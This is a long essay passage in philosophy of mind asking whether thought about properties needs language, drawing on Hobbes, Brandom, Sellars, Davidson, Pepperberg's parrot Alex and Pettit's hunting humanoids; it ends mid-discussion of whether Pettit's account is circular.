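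Hobbes writes that we give one universal name to many things because of "their similitude in some quality". An obvious objection is that we must notice this likeness before we can name things for it. We would then already have the property in mind, so the name cannot be what put it there.

A related objection concerns the world rather than the mind. Some commentators have argued that likeness, or the quality in which things are alike, is itself a universal, so Hobbes contradicts his claim that only names are universal. Duncan replies that Hobbes was answering a different question, about how general words work. For Hobbes, the similarity of one white thing to another is nothing over and above the whiteness of each. That may clear him of contradiction, but Duncan also holds that, for Hobbes, we apply general names by *recognising* similarities, and the first objection is about that recognition.

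Fodor generalised that objection in his argument about word learning. He treated learning a word as guessing what it applies to and then testing the guess, and nobody can test a guess about triangles without already being able to represent them.

The usual reply is that the learner does not have to guess anything, because sensitisation is enough for *applying* a name consistently, and that much seems correct.

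The reply also depends on the name giving the person something to attend to, which is harder to defend. Pettit's pigeon applies its trained sound, "troor", consistently but gains nothing from it. In a more promising case, a person calls many things "triangle" without knowing why, and then wonders what the things with that name have in common. The person can now compare them and discover that they all have three straight sides. This isn't circular, because "the things I call by this name" picks out the right things without using the idea of a triangle, although it does require the idea of a name.

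The word "triangle" is also a pattern, because its sound varies in pitch and speed each time someone says it. Recognising all of these sounds as the same word takes only more sensitisation, but thinking about the word as a topic looks like thinking about a property that many sounds share. If a wordless mind can't think about what triangles share, we need to explain why it could think about what those sounds share. A lasting object, such as a scratch on a wall or a token that someone can pick up, avoids some of this difficulty, since the person can look at one thing and keep returning to it.

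Nelson and Priselac's condition, that the likeness which prompts the naming must differ from the one that the word reveals, is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a child first says "triangle" only for figures that look like a slice of pizza. The overall look prompts the word. Later the child learns to count sides, accepts a long thin triangle that looks nothing like pizza, and rejects a slice with a curved crust. The child now uses the same word for a more exact likeness. Hobbes says nothing about likenesses that affect us unnoticed, and Tabb thinks Pettit's talk of them is foreign to the seventeenth century. But the idea is coherent, and it is enough to show that thought about a property doesn't have to come before its name. It doesn't show that the name brings the thought about, since counting the sides may have done that.

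### Triangles among the Mundurucu

Nobody has run Hobbes's thought experiment, but psychologists have tested the understanding of geometry in people with no schooling in it. *Flexible intuitions of Euclidean geometry in an Amazonian indigene group* (Izard, Pica and colleagues, 2011) studied the Mundurucu, whose language has no words for right angles or parallel lines. An earlier study, *Core Knowledge of geometry in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, used two nonverbal tests and found that the Mundurucu had geometrical intuitions despite having no schooling, maps or rich geometrical vocabulary.

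In the 2011 triangle test, participants saw the two bottom corners of a triangle on a screen, with arrows pointing towards the missing top. They pointed to where the top corner would be and then showed its angle with their hands or a hinged measuring device. Izard and colleagues added this angle to the two on the screen. The average totals for Mundurucu adults, Mundurucu children, American adults and French children were all between 179.9 and 184.1 degrees.

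Participants also did the test on a sphere, where the angles of a triangle add up to more than 180 degrees. On a globe, for example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. The average totals rose, as they should, to between 189.3 and 201.5 degrees. The sphere also shows that Hobbes's speaker left out a condition. If lines like the equator count as straight, his result depends on a flat surface as well as straight sides and three angles, so his bold conclusion about all triangles is false.

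These results need not count against Hobbes, even though the answers of people without the vocabulary of geometry agree with the theorem. Each answer was about a single triangle, and the researchers did the adding up. A person could get every triangle about right and have no opinion about triangles in general, just as Hobbes's deaf man could if he repeated his labour each time.

In *The statistical shape of geometric reasoning*, Hart, Dillon and colleagues (2018) report evidence that people do work this way. They asked 40 educated American adults to locate the missing corners of triangles whose sides varied in length by a factor of 75. The spread of the answers grew roughly as *L*^0.77, where *L* is the length of a side, so doubling the length multiplied the spread by only about 1.7. If people simply drew straight lines at slightly wrong angles, the spread would at least double. Hart and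 colleagues explain this by supposing that people extend each side bit by bit in imagination and correct its direction as they go.

They then asked 407 adults general questions. One question was what happens to a triangle's third angle if the other two corners move further apart but keep their angles. It stays the same, because the three angles always add up to 180°. On this question and its counterpart, about corners moving closer together, people did no better than chance, and tended to think that a bigger triangle had a bigger third angle. Years of schooling made no significant difference. These people had language, and many had probably met the theorem at school, yet they seem to have imagined a new triangle instead of applying a rule. So having the name isn't *sufficient* for using the general truth, but Hobbes claimed only that it was necessary.

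The other test in the 2011 study comes closer to his claim. Izard and colleagues described a flat, endless world of villages and straight paths to 22 Mundurucu adults and 8 children, and asked what was possible there, such as whether a path could cross only one of two paths that never meet. The adults answered 93.1 per cent of the questions about the flat world correctly, and the children 95.8 per cent. These are judgements about what can and can't happen in general, and the participants made them without a word for "parallel".

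The Mundurucu results show that the specialised word isn't necessary. But the researchers asked their questions in words, and "paths that never meet" would count as a name under Hobbes's rule about phrases. The Mundurucu have a language, though they lack schooling in geometry. Hobbes's man has no language at all, so we can't infer what he could do from any result with speakers.

Deaf people don't provide the missing test either, though Hobbes's choice of example suggests that they might. Those who use a sign language have a full language. Deaf children who grow up without access to one commonly invent gestures (home signs) to communicate with those around them. Hobbes ought to count these as signs, since he allows for visible marks and mentions people who counted on their fingers before they had number words. A home signer who saw that the result held for every triangle would therefore not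 refute him, nor would a home signer's failure to see it confirm his view, since a lack of schooling or of people to talk to could explain the failure just as well.

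## A parrot that says "red"

Hobbes assumed that a man who has the word "triangle" also understands it. The American philosopher Robert Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, without understanding the word. A person reporting on the same things would say the same words at the same moments. Wanderer notes in *Parrots* that Brandom has introduced his account of mind and language with this comparison several times.

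In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom compares the parrot to a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees and a lump of iron that rusts in some surroundings but not in others. Each responds reliably to one kind of circumstance, so each sorts its surroundings in a minimal sense. Brandom accepts that the person understands "red" and the parrot doesn't, but thinks this explains little until we know what the understanding consists in.

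### What follows from "That's red"

His answer is that a speaker has the concept of red only if they know what follows from calling a thing red, what would support it and what it excludes. For three simple claims about one object, the connections look like this:

| Claim | Follows from | Implies | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's red" | "That's scarlet" | "That's coloured" | "That's green" |
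| "That's green" | "That's emerald" | "That's coloured" | "That's red" |
| "That's coloured" | "That's red" or "That's green" | "That's red, or green, or some other colour" | "That's colourless" |

The exclusions apply to a single patch of surface, since a striped tie can be both red and green. The implications hold in only one direction. Someone who hears that a car is coloured and concludes that it is red has made a mistake, and a speaker with the concept can recognise it. This knowledge is practical. A child who answers "No, it's green!" when someone calls the grass red treats the two claims as incompatible, and can do so without being able to state a rule.

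The child does not need logic either. "This is red, so this is coloured" is a good inference because of what "red" and "coloured" mean, and it would be a bad one with most other words in their place. Brandom calls such inferences *material*. His example is the inference from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" to "Princeton is to the ...".

On this view, a concept consists partly in its connections with others, so nobody can have only one. The parrot with its single phrase therefore doesn't have the concept of red. But a patient trainer could teach it more phrases, so that it said "That's coloured" after hearing "That's scarlet", and never said "green" and "red" of the same patch. Its utterances would then fit the table. Brandom would presumably still call them trained responses, because he wants the speaker to treat the steps as *correct*, for example by taking back "red" when someone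 shows that the thing is green. He sees this as part of a practice of making claims and giving and asking for reasons. Language enters his account through that practice, because knowing what follows from what isn't itself defined in terms of words.

This leaves room for animals. A dog that finds one of two cups empty and goes straight to the other for the food is acting as though "it's here" and "it's there" exclude each other. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can act for reasons of their own, although those reasons may be tied to one context, such as dealing with rivals. The reasons must connect with one another and the animal must be able to get things wrong, but it need not be able to use everything it knows in every inference. Hurley grants that such animals lack full conceptual abilities, so the argument does not refute Brandom, but it does suggest that there is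 a wide range of abilities between those of a thermostat and those of a speaker.

Passing Brandom's test is also not enough for having a concept in the strong sense. Every claim in the table is about the object in front of the speaker. Someone could handle all of them perfectly without ever thinking about redness itself, for example by thinking that it is more like orange than like blue.

### The assistant in the tie shop

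Brandom takes his central thought from Sellars, an earlier American philosopher. In his 1956 London lectures, *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars tells a story about John, who works in a tie shop. John has learned colour words in the usual way, except that he has only ever seen things in standard conditions. Then the shop gets electric light. John offers a neighbour a tie that he calls green. The neighbour says that it isn't green and takes him outside, where John sees that it is blue. Taking a tie outside doesn't change its colour, so John can't have *seen* that it was green.

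At first he learns only to suppress "It's green" indoors and to say "It's blue", which he infers rather than sees. Later he learns to say "It looks green, but take it outside and see."

Sellars thinks that the idea of looking green depends on the idea of being green, so John hasn't discovered something more basic than the tie's colour when he discovers how it looks to him. When John says that the tie looks green, he reports an experience just like that of seeing a green tie, but declines to claim that the tie *is* green. He couldn't decline to make that claim without understanding it. To have the idea of being green, he must also know in what conditions he can tell a thing's colour by looking. It isn't enough to call green things "green" reliably in good light, because the speaker must also know that the light is good, which takes a whole "battery" of other concepts.

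This seems to make colour words impossible to learn, since the learner would need all the concepts before having any. Sellars replies that a child picks up many separate habits of response, which amount to concepts only once the child has enough of them. Until then, a child who says "green" is doing much the same thing as the parrot that says "red".

Sellars calls his general view *psychological nominalism*. It holds that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts is "a linguistic affair". One objection is that people must notice a likeness before they can name things for it. Sellars agrees that if they had to, learning the word could not explain their awareness of the likeness. He concludes that the link between "red" and red things must form without any such awareness. Babies have sensations of red, which help to cause the link, but on his view having a sensation of red is not yet being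 aware of redness. He doesn't simply equate thinking with talking, and he regards a bare association between words and things as far too crude an account of even the simplest concept.

The most developed reply to this approach is Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). Burge argues that perception already distinguishes a thing from its varying appearances, without concepts or language. White paper sends far less light to the eye at dusk than at noon, but it still looks white. A friend who walks away casts a shrinking image on the retina but doesn't seem to shrink. Psychologists call these abilities *constancies*, and many animals have them. Bees, for example, can recognise a colour under different lighting. Burge concludes that the bee's visual state represents the surface of the flower and not just the light reaching its eye. The state can therefore be accurate or inaccurate, even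 though the bee has no concept of accuracy.

On Burge's view, John's trouble with the tie is a failure of colour constancy, and what he learns to say compensates for it. This view is a strong objection to Sellars's further claim that even awareness of *particular* things is linguistic. Sellars could insist that the bee merely responds in a complicated way, but he would then need to explain why a state that represents a flower correctly or incorrectly doesn't count as awareness.

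Constancy is a weaker objection to what Sellars says about sorts. Burge himself holds that perception is not conceptual. It attributes a colour to a surface in view, but the colour itself is never the topic. Constancy also works without the bee doubting anything, whereas John comes to doubt what he sees and goes outside to check. An ape that carried an object it was unsure about into better light before choosing would be acting more like John.

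### Surprise and the concept of error

Davidson's argument is about belief of any kind. If it works, the pigeon doesn't even believe of one door that it is triangular. In his essay "Rational Animals" (1982), he imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, emptying the pocket and finding no coin. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A creature that has beliefs must be capable of surprise.
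2. To be surprised is to realise that something one believed was false.
3. That realisation is a belief about a belief, and it takes the concept of error, or of the difference between what one believes and what is so.
4. Only communication with others about a shared world can give a creature that concept.
5. So a creature without language has no beliefs.

The idea behind step 4 is that a creature on its own has nothing to compare its responses with, while two speakers who disagree about the same thing can see that one of them must be wrong. Davidson admits in the essay that he doesn't know how to show that this is the only way to get the concept, and says only that he can't think of another.

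Step 2 looks weaker still. A dog that expects food in its bowl and finds none may start, sniff about and search the floor. The dog seems surprised, but its surprise could be entirely about the bowl. It needs an expectation and some response to the mismatch, but not the further thought that its expectation was false. Similarly, in the learning rule for pigeons, the difference between expected and actual grain drives learning, and nobody would credit the bird with a concept of belief for that reason.

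Davidson could reply that he means a richer kind of surprise, which includes recognising the mistake. Step 2 would then be true by definition, but step 1 would lose its plausibility. It is easy to accept that any believer's expectations must sometimes turn out wrong, but much harder to see why any believer must also be able to reflect on this. Burge's account of perception adds to the doubt, because it describes how a creature can be wrong without being able to think that it is.

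Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, finds a similar problem with the phrase "concept of belief". It could mean what psychologists measure with the false-belief test, in which a child has to predict where someone will look for a toy that was moved without that person seeing. Many three-year-olds fail that test but clearly have beliefs. It could mean only a sense that there is a world independent of oneself. A believer may well need that, but it doesn't obviously require language. Or it could mean something in between, an ability to attribute mental states of some kind. Roskies concludes that the argument has a false premise on each reading, and is invalid if the meaning shifts between premises.

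One can reject Davidson's argument and still hold that language helps to make beliefs what they are. In *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) argues that perception and dispositions to act come first, and that what a speaker believes depends partly on these and partly on what sentences mean in the language of the speaker's community. Someone who holds this view can accept most of what Burge says about bees, because the view makes only speakers' beliefs depend on language and allows that other creatures can perceive and act on the world without language.

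Davidson's argument applies to properties only indirectly, because a creature with no beliefs would have no beliefs about redness. A narrower version about classification might do better, since suspecting that one has *misclassified* something does seem to require some idea of error. The apes that O'Madagain and his colleagues tested don't refute this version, because they were only checking where a reward was.

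### Sentences as carriers of thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez accepts that animals without language have beliefs and act on them for reasons. In *Thinking without Words* (2003), he argues that what they can't do is think about thoughts:

1. To think about a thought, such as whether it is true or what supports it, the thinker must be able to hold that thought in view.
2. The thinker can do this only if something carries the thought, and the thinker can consciously attend to the carrier.
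3. The carrier must display the thought's structure, because whether one thought supports another depends on how each is put together.
4. Only sentences of a public language do both. Images and maps don't display the structure, and if the brain uses an inner code, we can't consciously attend to its sentences.
5. So thinking about thoughts requires a public language.

As an example of step 3, someone who wonders whether "if the cup is red, it came from Anna's kitchen" is true has to keep the "if" in mind. A picture can show a red cup in a kitchen, but no part of the picture stands for "if".

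Critics have most reason to resist step 2. To think about a tree, a person must be in a mental state that represents the tree, but doesn't have to inspect that state. Thinking about Anna's belief that it is raining might work the same way. The thinker would need a state that represents her belief, but that state could do so without being open to inspection. Bermúdez's argument is more convincing for deliberate reflection, in which a person lays out and tests their own reasons, than for simply expecting someone to act on their beliefs.

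A parallel argument that thinking about redness requires a word would have no obvious counterpart to step 3, because redness is a basic property and has no definition whose parts a carrier would have to display. A thinker might well still need something to hold the property in view. But a scrap of red cloth, which would be at most a private mark, might do, provided that the creature could use it to stand for the colour and not merely see it as one more red thing.

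### Alex

Brandom's parrot can say one thing about one object at a time, but a real parrot did considerably more. The psychologist Irene Pepperberg began working with Alex, an African grey, in 1977, and taught him English labels for more than 80 objects. He could also name an object's colour or shape, depending on which she asked for. *Acquisition of the same/different concept by an African Grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)* (Pepperberg, 1987) describes the next stage, in which a trainer showed him two objects and asked "What's same?" or "What's different?" The right answer was "colour", "shape" or "mah-mah", his word for material. For example, if he was asked what was the same about a red wooden triangle and a green rawhide triangle, the right answer was "shape", not "triangle" or "3-corner".

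Alex learned by watching one person hold up two objects and question a second person, who got the objects for a right answer and was scolded for a wrong one. The two people often swapped roles, and Alex could join in. All the training objects were red, green or blue, triangular or square, and made of wood or rawhide. Early on, Alex often named the particular feature, such as "yellow", when he should have said "colour".

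The tests took place between February 1984 and April 1986, with only one or two of these questions in each session, mixed in with other kinds of questions. He gave the right answer first time in 69 of 99 cases (69.7 per cent) when the pairs were similar but not identical to the training objects, and in 79 of 96 (82.3 per cent) when they included unfamiliar objects. Guessing among the three words would have given about 33 per cent. Pepperberg records that many of the unfamiliar objects had only sat on a shelf in the laboratory for a while, and that some were made of materials he had no word for. She suggests that he paid closer attention to them because he got to keep and chew the objects when he was right.

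Alex could have earned these scores without using the question. The two objects matched in only one of three respects when the question was "What's same?" and differed in only one when it was "What's different?", so naming the odd respect out would always have been right. Pepperberg therefore added trials with two correct answers. Shown a yellow and a blue wooden triangle and asked "What's same?", Alex could correctly say "shape" or "mah-mah", while a bird that had learned only to name the odd respect would say "colour". His first answer was right on 49 of 55 such trials, or 89.1 per cent, where guessing would have given about 67 per cent, so he must have been using the question.

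In a later study, *Comprehension of "absence" by an African Grey parrot* (Pepperberg, 1988), Alex also learned to answer "none" when two objects had nothing in common or didn't differ at all. He was right on 80.9 to 83.9 per cent of familiar pairs and 72.5 to 78.4 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

A sceptic will first worry about cueing, in which an animal picks up the answer from a person's unconscious movements. The people who tested Alex had never trained him on this task. The principal trainer sat with her back to him and repeated aloud what she heard. She didn't know which objects he was looking at, which guarded against her hearing the answer she hoped for. This doesn't completely rule out cues from the person holding the objects, who could see the right answer, though it is hard to see how an accidental gesture could convey a specific word such as "mah-mah".

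Alex was also only one bird. *Abstract concept formation in African grey parrots* partly addresses this limitation. It reports that four greys learned to match by sameness with just eight cards, and all four then matched completely new ones. But matching is an easier task than Alex's, which was to say in which respect two visibly different things were alike. As Blaisdell and Cook (2005) recount, the psychologist David Premack objected that an animal may match things simply because they look similar, without any abstract code for the relation.

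Alex had years of word training, so it is hard to tell whether the words gave him the ability to compare things in one respect at a time or let him show an ability he already had. Pepperberg says she can't tell which from her results.

### Whether "colour" makes colour a topic

The added features in a picture can't explain Alex's answers in the way that they explain the pigeons' pecking. Whether blue in one object counts towards "colour" depends on the other object and on the question. It does if the other object is blue too and the question is "What's same?", or if the other object isn't blue and the question is "What's different?" A weighted sum of separate features takes no account of that. But a slightly more complicated rule does. For each respect *d* (colour, shape or material), let *m*(*d*) be 1 if the two objects match and 0 if they don't:

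- "What's same?": name a *d* for which *m*(*d*) = 1.
- "What's different?": name a *d* for which *m*(*d*) = 0.

If no respect qualifies, the answer is "none". A machine with three detectors could follow this rule, and we would have no more reason to say that it thinks about colour than that a thermostat thinks about heat. So naming the respect in which things are alike isn't enough to make a property an object of thought.

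Even so, Alex could do more than the imagined parrot, or the pigeon that says "troor". Shown the same two objects, he could pick out their colour or their shape, depending on the question. This is reasonable evidence that he could attend to one respect and ignore the others, which the pigeons with the striped discs apparently didn't do. He also had something like the beginnings of Brandom's connections, since he treated "green" as an answer to "What colour?" and not to "What shape?" The experiments don't show that he would have withdrawn an answer for a reason, or drawn a conclusion from something he had only been told. A trainer could test the second ability by telling him that there was a green wooden triangle under a box, holding up a blue one and asking what was different. If Alex answered "colour", he would be using "green" without seeing anything green.

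The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee, objected to the work on similar grounds. He thought that something outside the bird always guided its response. That fairly describes the same–different trials, but it overlooks Alex's requests. Alex asked for corks, walnuts and keys by name, and in an earlier study he seemed to want what he asked for in about three-quarters of cases. If someone brought the wrong thing, he usually said "no" and asked again. He could evidently want a walnut before anyone showed him one. But a bird can want a walnut to eat without ever having considered what walnuts have in common.

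## Hunters who name an animal: Pettit's thought experiment

A parrot can want a walnut on its own, but Pettit thinks that something changes when several creatures have to want the same kind of thing together. His argument for this starts with the pigeon and moves on to imaginary creatures he calls *humanoids*. They have our general make-up, work together and teach their young, but they lack an ability he calls following a rule. He asks whether working together and teaching would lead them to acquire it.

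Pettit calls this method a *pragmatic genealogy*, and the events it describes need never have happened. One of his models is the philosopher David Lewis's account of conventions. Lewis began with creatures that had no conventions but kept meeting on the road and had to choose a side. Each would tend to do whatever had worked before, and soon they would all keep to the same side and expect others to do so. They would then have a convention, although nobody had proposed one. Pettit hopes to explain rules in the same way, through steps likely enough that they don't depend on luck.

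### What makes one way of going on correct

Following a rule, in Pettit's sense, means trying to get something right while being aware that one may fail. An air-conditioning system keeps a room at a steady temperature without trying to, whereas a person who wonders whether a coat is crimson is trying to get it right, and can look harder or take the coat to the window. Most of the time we go by habit, which Pettit also counts as rule-following, provided that the person would step in if something seemed wrong. He compares this to a cowboy who strolls behind his cattle singing and steps in only if one of them strays. For example, someone may take a pepper for a tomato out of habit and ask what it is only after biting into it.

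Some rules come with a formula. Pettit defines a pattern by contrast with a random set: if a set has a pattern, there is a shorter way of presenting it than listing its members. The formula for the Fibonacci series, which adds the last two numbers to get the next, is such a shortcut. But someone who has seen only part of the series might hit on a different shortcut. Take the number *e* (about 2.718), raise it to the power (*n* − 1)/2, and round up to a whole number. For *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the results are

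1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 91 …

The first ten numbers are the Fibonacci numbers after the opening 0, but the next Fibonacci number is 89. So ten examples don't settle how to go on, and no finite number would, because somebody could always find another rule that fits them all.

The Fibonacci formula does settle it, but only for someone who already knows what a sum is. The philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raised the same doubt about sums. Imagine a person who has never added a number as large as 57, and define an operation called "quus":

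*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone answers 125 when asked for 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant quus, so they should answer 5. Every sum they have done before fits both plus and quus. Defining "plus" in terms of counting would only raise the same doubt about "counting". Sooner or later we have to rely on patterns that we recognise without a formula, and then it is hard to say what makes one way of continuing them correct.

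Kripke presented this as his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, and philosophers speak of "Kripke's Wittgenstein" because many doubt that Wittgenstein held the view. Kripke argues that several answers fail. The person might claim to grasp the meaning of "plus" in a flash, or to hear an inner voice, but an inner voice could mislead them. Their disposition to say 125 doesn't help either, because a disposition settles only what someone will say, and a tired person who is disposed to make slips still gets the sum wrong. Kripke writes that what we mean "should tell me what I ought to do in each new instance". Since nothing seems to do this, Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up on finding a fact that determines which rule the person follows. On this view, to say that they follow the rule for addition is only to approve of them for giving the answers that most of us give.

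Pettit thinks this gives up too much. He wants to find something that people actually try to follow and could fail to follow.

### From sensitisation to a shared quarry

The humanoids in Pettit's thought experiment start with the same abilities as the pigeon. In *Minds that speak decide about how to judge and what to think*, a handout for one of his Locke Lectures, Pettit defines an agent as a system that reliably acts for its purposes according to how it represents its surroundings. A sunflower that tracks the sun has a purpose but isn't an agent, whereas a bird is, and so are the humanoids. They can recognise food, predators, safe places and good material for tools, and believe of a given plant that it is food. But this only gives them the kind of disposition that Kripke's Wittgenstein found inadequate. It determines how they will respond to the next plant but doesn't give them anything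 to aim at.

Suppose next that they must hunt together or starve. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that our ancestors were in this position between about 400,000 and 150,000 years ago, and he finds that children are ready to act jointly between the ages of one and three. Toddlers roll a ball back and forth, build towers together, and protest when a partner lets them down. Tomasello thinks that only humans act jointly in this sense. Pettit accepts this for convenience, but his own argument doesn't depend on it.

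An animal that feeds alone needn't have any particular quarry in mind when it sets out. Pettit supposes that it has a general drive to find food, which turns into the pursuit of *this* animal once one comes into sight. Hunters who plan together need something more. Each has to believe that the others want to catch a certain sort of animal, and there may be no such animal around for the belief to be about. So the belief is about the sort. Compare:

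- The pigeon believes that *this door* is triangular.
- The hunter believes that *this sort of animal* is what the others want to catch.

The pigeon believes that the door is triangular, whereas the hunter has a belief about the sort of animal itself, namely that the others want it. Pettit adds that each hunter must assume that the others recognise the same sort and that they assume he does too.

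### "Tigroo" and "troor"

The hunters come to call their quarry "tigroo". The pigeon that has learned to utter "troor" at triangular doors might be just as accurate, but Pettit thinks the two sounds work differently. Like the peck, "troor" is one more effect of the bird's belief about the door. A hunter already has the sort of animal in mind and uses "tigroo" to mark it, so his companions can take the sound to express his belief that an animal of that sort is here.

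The difference is clearest when no instance is present. Pettit gives the humanoids a second word, "ganting", for something they do together. If someone calls out "ganting" when nobody is doing it, the others will take it as a proposal to start. The pigeon has no comparable use for "troor" when there is no door.

In this version of the story, the need to hunt together makes the sort of animal salient and the word comes afterwards, but Pettit does not insist on that order. He allows that a pattern might become salient without any sign, if the humanoids can take one instance, or an imitation of one, as an example of the whole class. A tailor's swatch works like this, since the customer attends to its colour and weave and ignores its size. But a hunter who imitated the animal's walk for his companions would already be using a public sign, because he would be making a gesture to convey something.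 The pattern becomes salient without signs only if each hunter notices the example without anyone presenting it.

Pettit also allows that joint action and signs might have developed together, each helping the other. He leaves open that signs had to come first because no class could become an object of attention without them, a view he describes as close to Hobbes's. He says signs would certainly make the humanoids much better at acting together, and that joint action might not have spread without them. So the 2023 paper is compatible with the claim that thinking about a property requires a public sign, but Pettit doesn't argue for that claim there.

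Other animals show that the ingredients of a simple language can exist separately. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth studied vervet monkeys in Kenya, which give different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that hears the eagle call acts much as if it had seen an eagle, and its response depends on whether it is on the ground or in a tree. The hearers therefore seem to gain information instead of following a fixed routine, but the callers may not intend to inform anyone.

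Chimpanzees show something closer to that intention. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009, 2012) studied chimpanzees in adjoining enclosures. One needs a stick to get food, sees a suitable one next door and reaches towards it, although the stick is plainly out of reach. The neighbour generally passes it over. On Pettit's reading, the first chimpanzee gets what it wants by letting the other see what it wants, which the philosopher Paul Grice took to be the mark of communication.

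A species that used signs like the vervets' with intentions like the chimpanzees' would have a simple language. Pettit said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, *Mindscape*, that this makes the appearance of language less mysterious, though he does not claim to explain how it happened.

### Two hunters at dusk

Even with a word, the humanoids don't follow a rule. Suppose two of them see a striped animal at dusk. One calls "tigroo" and the other refuses to join in. Nothing in the story so far gives either reason to think that somebody has made a mistake. Each uses the word for the sort he is sensitised to, and the two sorts may differ slightly in borderline cases. They might be puzzled for a moment, abandon the hunt and walk away.

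Considering one hunter alone doesn't help. His sensitisation prompts him to say "tigroo" and is also his only standard for whether the animal is a tigroo. Because he can't misapply the word, there is no correct use for him to aim at. Pettit calls this a *solipsistic* rule and denies that it is the kind of rule we follow. He also notes that the hunter might intend to use the word properly today, and again tomorrow, without forming the general intention to use it only for tigroos.

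Pettit's solution is teaching. When someone teaches an apprentice to tell edible plants from poisonous ones, both assume that there is one pattern to recognise. When two humanoids who are used to this disagree about the animal, they will assume that they are still talking about the same sort. If both are generally good at spotting it, one of them must have made a mistake. Either his evidence was restricted, perhaps by distance, or something such as colour-blindness distorted his perception of it. Pettit, citing Davidson, uses the term *triangulation* for comparing responses to the same thing and treating a difference as a sign that someone is mistaken.

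Sometimes it is obvious who is at fault. If it isn't, Pettit expects the humanoids to ask around and go with the majority, since one person is more likely to be colour-blind than to be the only one who sees the colour properly. In time they learn what tends to mislead people, such as distance or poor light, and can spot it without a vote. If they never resolve a dispute, they can agree to ignore the case, each go on thinking that the other is wrong, or treat the property as vague in that range, as baldness is.

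A humanoid who gives way to the majority isn't just keeping the peace. Whether a telephone booth counts as a box may be up to us, and there the majority can't be wrong. The colour of a coat isn't up to us, and there the majority is only good evidence. Pettit's general formula for a basic property F is roughly this:

*x* is F if and only if *x* would strike competent observers as F when nothing was interfering with their evidence or their perception.

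The formula doesn't make anyone infallible, because everybody might overlook the same interference. Pettit mentions a recent suggestion that earlier generations were less sensitive to violet and missed it, which would explain why it began to appear in paintings only in the 1860s.

On this account, the person in Kripke's example should say 125 because that is what practised adders say when they are rested and have time to check. A sceptic will ask why tiredness counts as interference and being rested doesn't. Pettit answers that interference is whatever best explains a disagreement, assuming both sides are trying to follow the same pattern. This works when people actually disagree, but it helps less with numbers so large that nobody has ever added them. The sceptic can describe two ways of going on with those numbers, and no disagreement has yet arisen to explain.

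Pettit compares the humanoids to friends who know a way across a mountain park that none of them could draw on a map. Each can usually get from one landmark to the next, and they correct each other when someone strays. The comparison is good for routes the friends have already walked, but Kripke's sceptic is asking about cases that nobody has met. Pettit explains how creatures could come to regard their own responses as fallible, and so have something to aim at. He is less convincing on what fixes the one correct answer in a new case.

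### Humanoids who can already speak

In *When minds converse*, Pettit (2025) argues that our minds are special because we can speak, rather than the other way round. He starts with humanoids who already have a simple language, one that combines signs like the vervets' with intentions like the chimpanzees', and asks what having it would do to them. His 2019 Locke Lectures had the same starting point.

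Pettit gave Carroll an example. One humanoid is standing too low to make out a distant animal and asks another what it is. The other looks carefully and answers "lion". The one who asked learns what the animal is, but the one who answered has also learned something, since he may not have noticed the animal before. Once humanoids discover that they can learn by answering questions, they have a reason to question themselves. Pettit says that questioning oneself is thinking, in the sense of an intentional effort to arrive at a belief.

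The book also gives disagreement a role. In O'Madagain's example, one speaker says the deer are in the valley and another says they are on the mountain. They can't hunt together until they agree on where the deer are, so each needs to produce evidence, and speakers who expect such challenges learn to look for evidence before they speak. Pettit calls the resulting ability *judgement*, the first of six that he traces to conversation. The others include reasoning and holding one another to values.

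We should treat the two works separately. In the 2023 paper, hunters think about a sort of animal because they hunt together, and they may or may not need a sign to do so. The humanoids in the book have signs from the start, so their case could not show whether signs were necessary.

The hunters may also have some of what the earlier paper set out to explain, since on its account a creature that intentionally uses "lion" to tell others about a lion has that sort of animal in mind. The pigeon with its "troor" did not. Pettit could reply that the hunters only mean to alert each other to that particular animal. But a hunter who wonders whether a distant shape is a lion or a zebra seems to be choosing between sorts.

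### Whether a hunt needs beliefs about kinds

Many animals hunt in groups, but it isn't obvious that any of them has a belief about a kind of prey. If each animal in a pack approaches the prey to a safe distance, and then moves away from any packmate that is too close, the pack will tend to form a ring around the prey. Each animal is responding only to the prey and the packmates in front of it, even though the ring looks planned to an observer.

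Pettit's hunters settle on a quarry before they have seen one, so this isn't yet an objection to him. A critic can still try the same argument on them. Perhaps a hunter who sees his companion pick up the heavy spear merely expects the companion to charge if an animal that looks a certain way appears. That expectation could guide the hunter's own preparations without his ever thinking about that kind of animal.

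The critic's description is less convincing if the hunters have several kinds of animal to choose from. Suppose they set out to hunt tigroos and let an easy deer go, although they would have taken it if they had been hunting deer. They then keep track of which sort they are after, and act on it, with no tigroo in sight. That is much closer to having the sort in mind. Tomasello's toddlers don't provide evidence of this, since the ball and the blocks are right in front of them.

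Pettit's remarks on teaching raise a further difficulty. He doesn't want to credit the humanoids with elaborate reasoning, so he says that teacher and learner may *assume* a common pattern only in the sense that they are disposed, perhaps unwittingly, to act as its existence would require. But if that is enough for assuming something, hunters could assume that their companions are after the same sort of animal merely by being disposed to act accordingly, and no one would have to think about the sort itself. Pettit needs "assume" to mean more in the hunt than in the lesson, and he doesn't explain why it should.

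### Whether the account assumes what it explains

The philosopher Alex Miller has suggested that Pettit's genealogy may be circular, because it relies on the rule-following it is meant to explain. Pettit says his 2023 paper might be read as a response. The worry arises because a teacher who corrects a pupil seems already to regard one answer as right and another as wrong, as does a toddler who protests that a partner isn't building the tower properly. If creatures need the idea of a mistake before they can teach, they can't get that idea from teaching.

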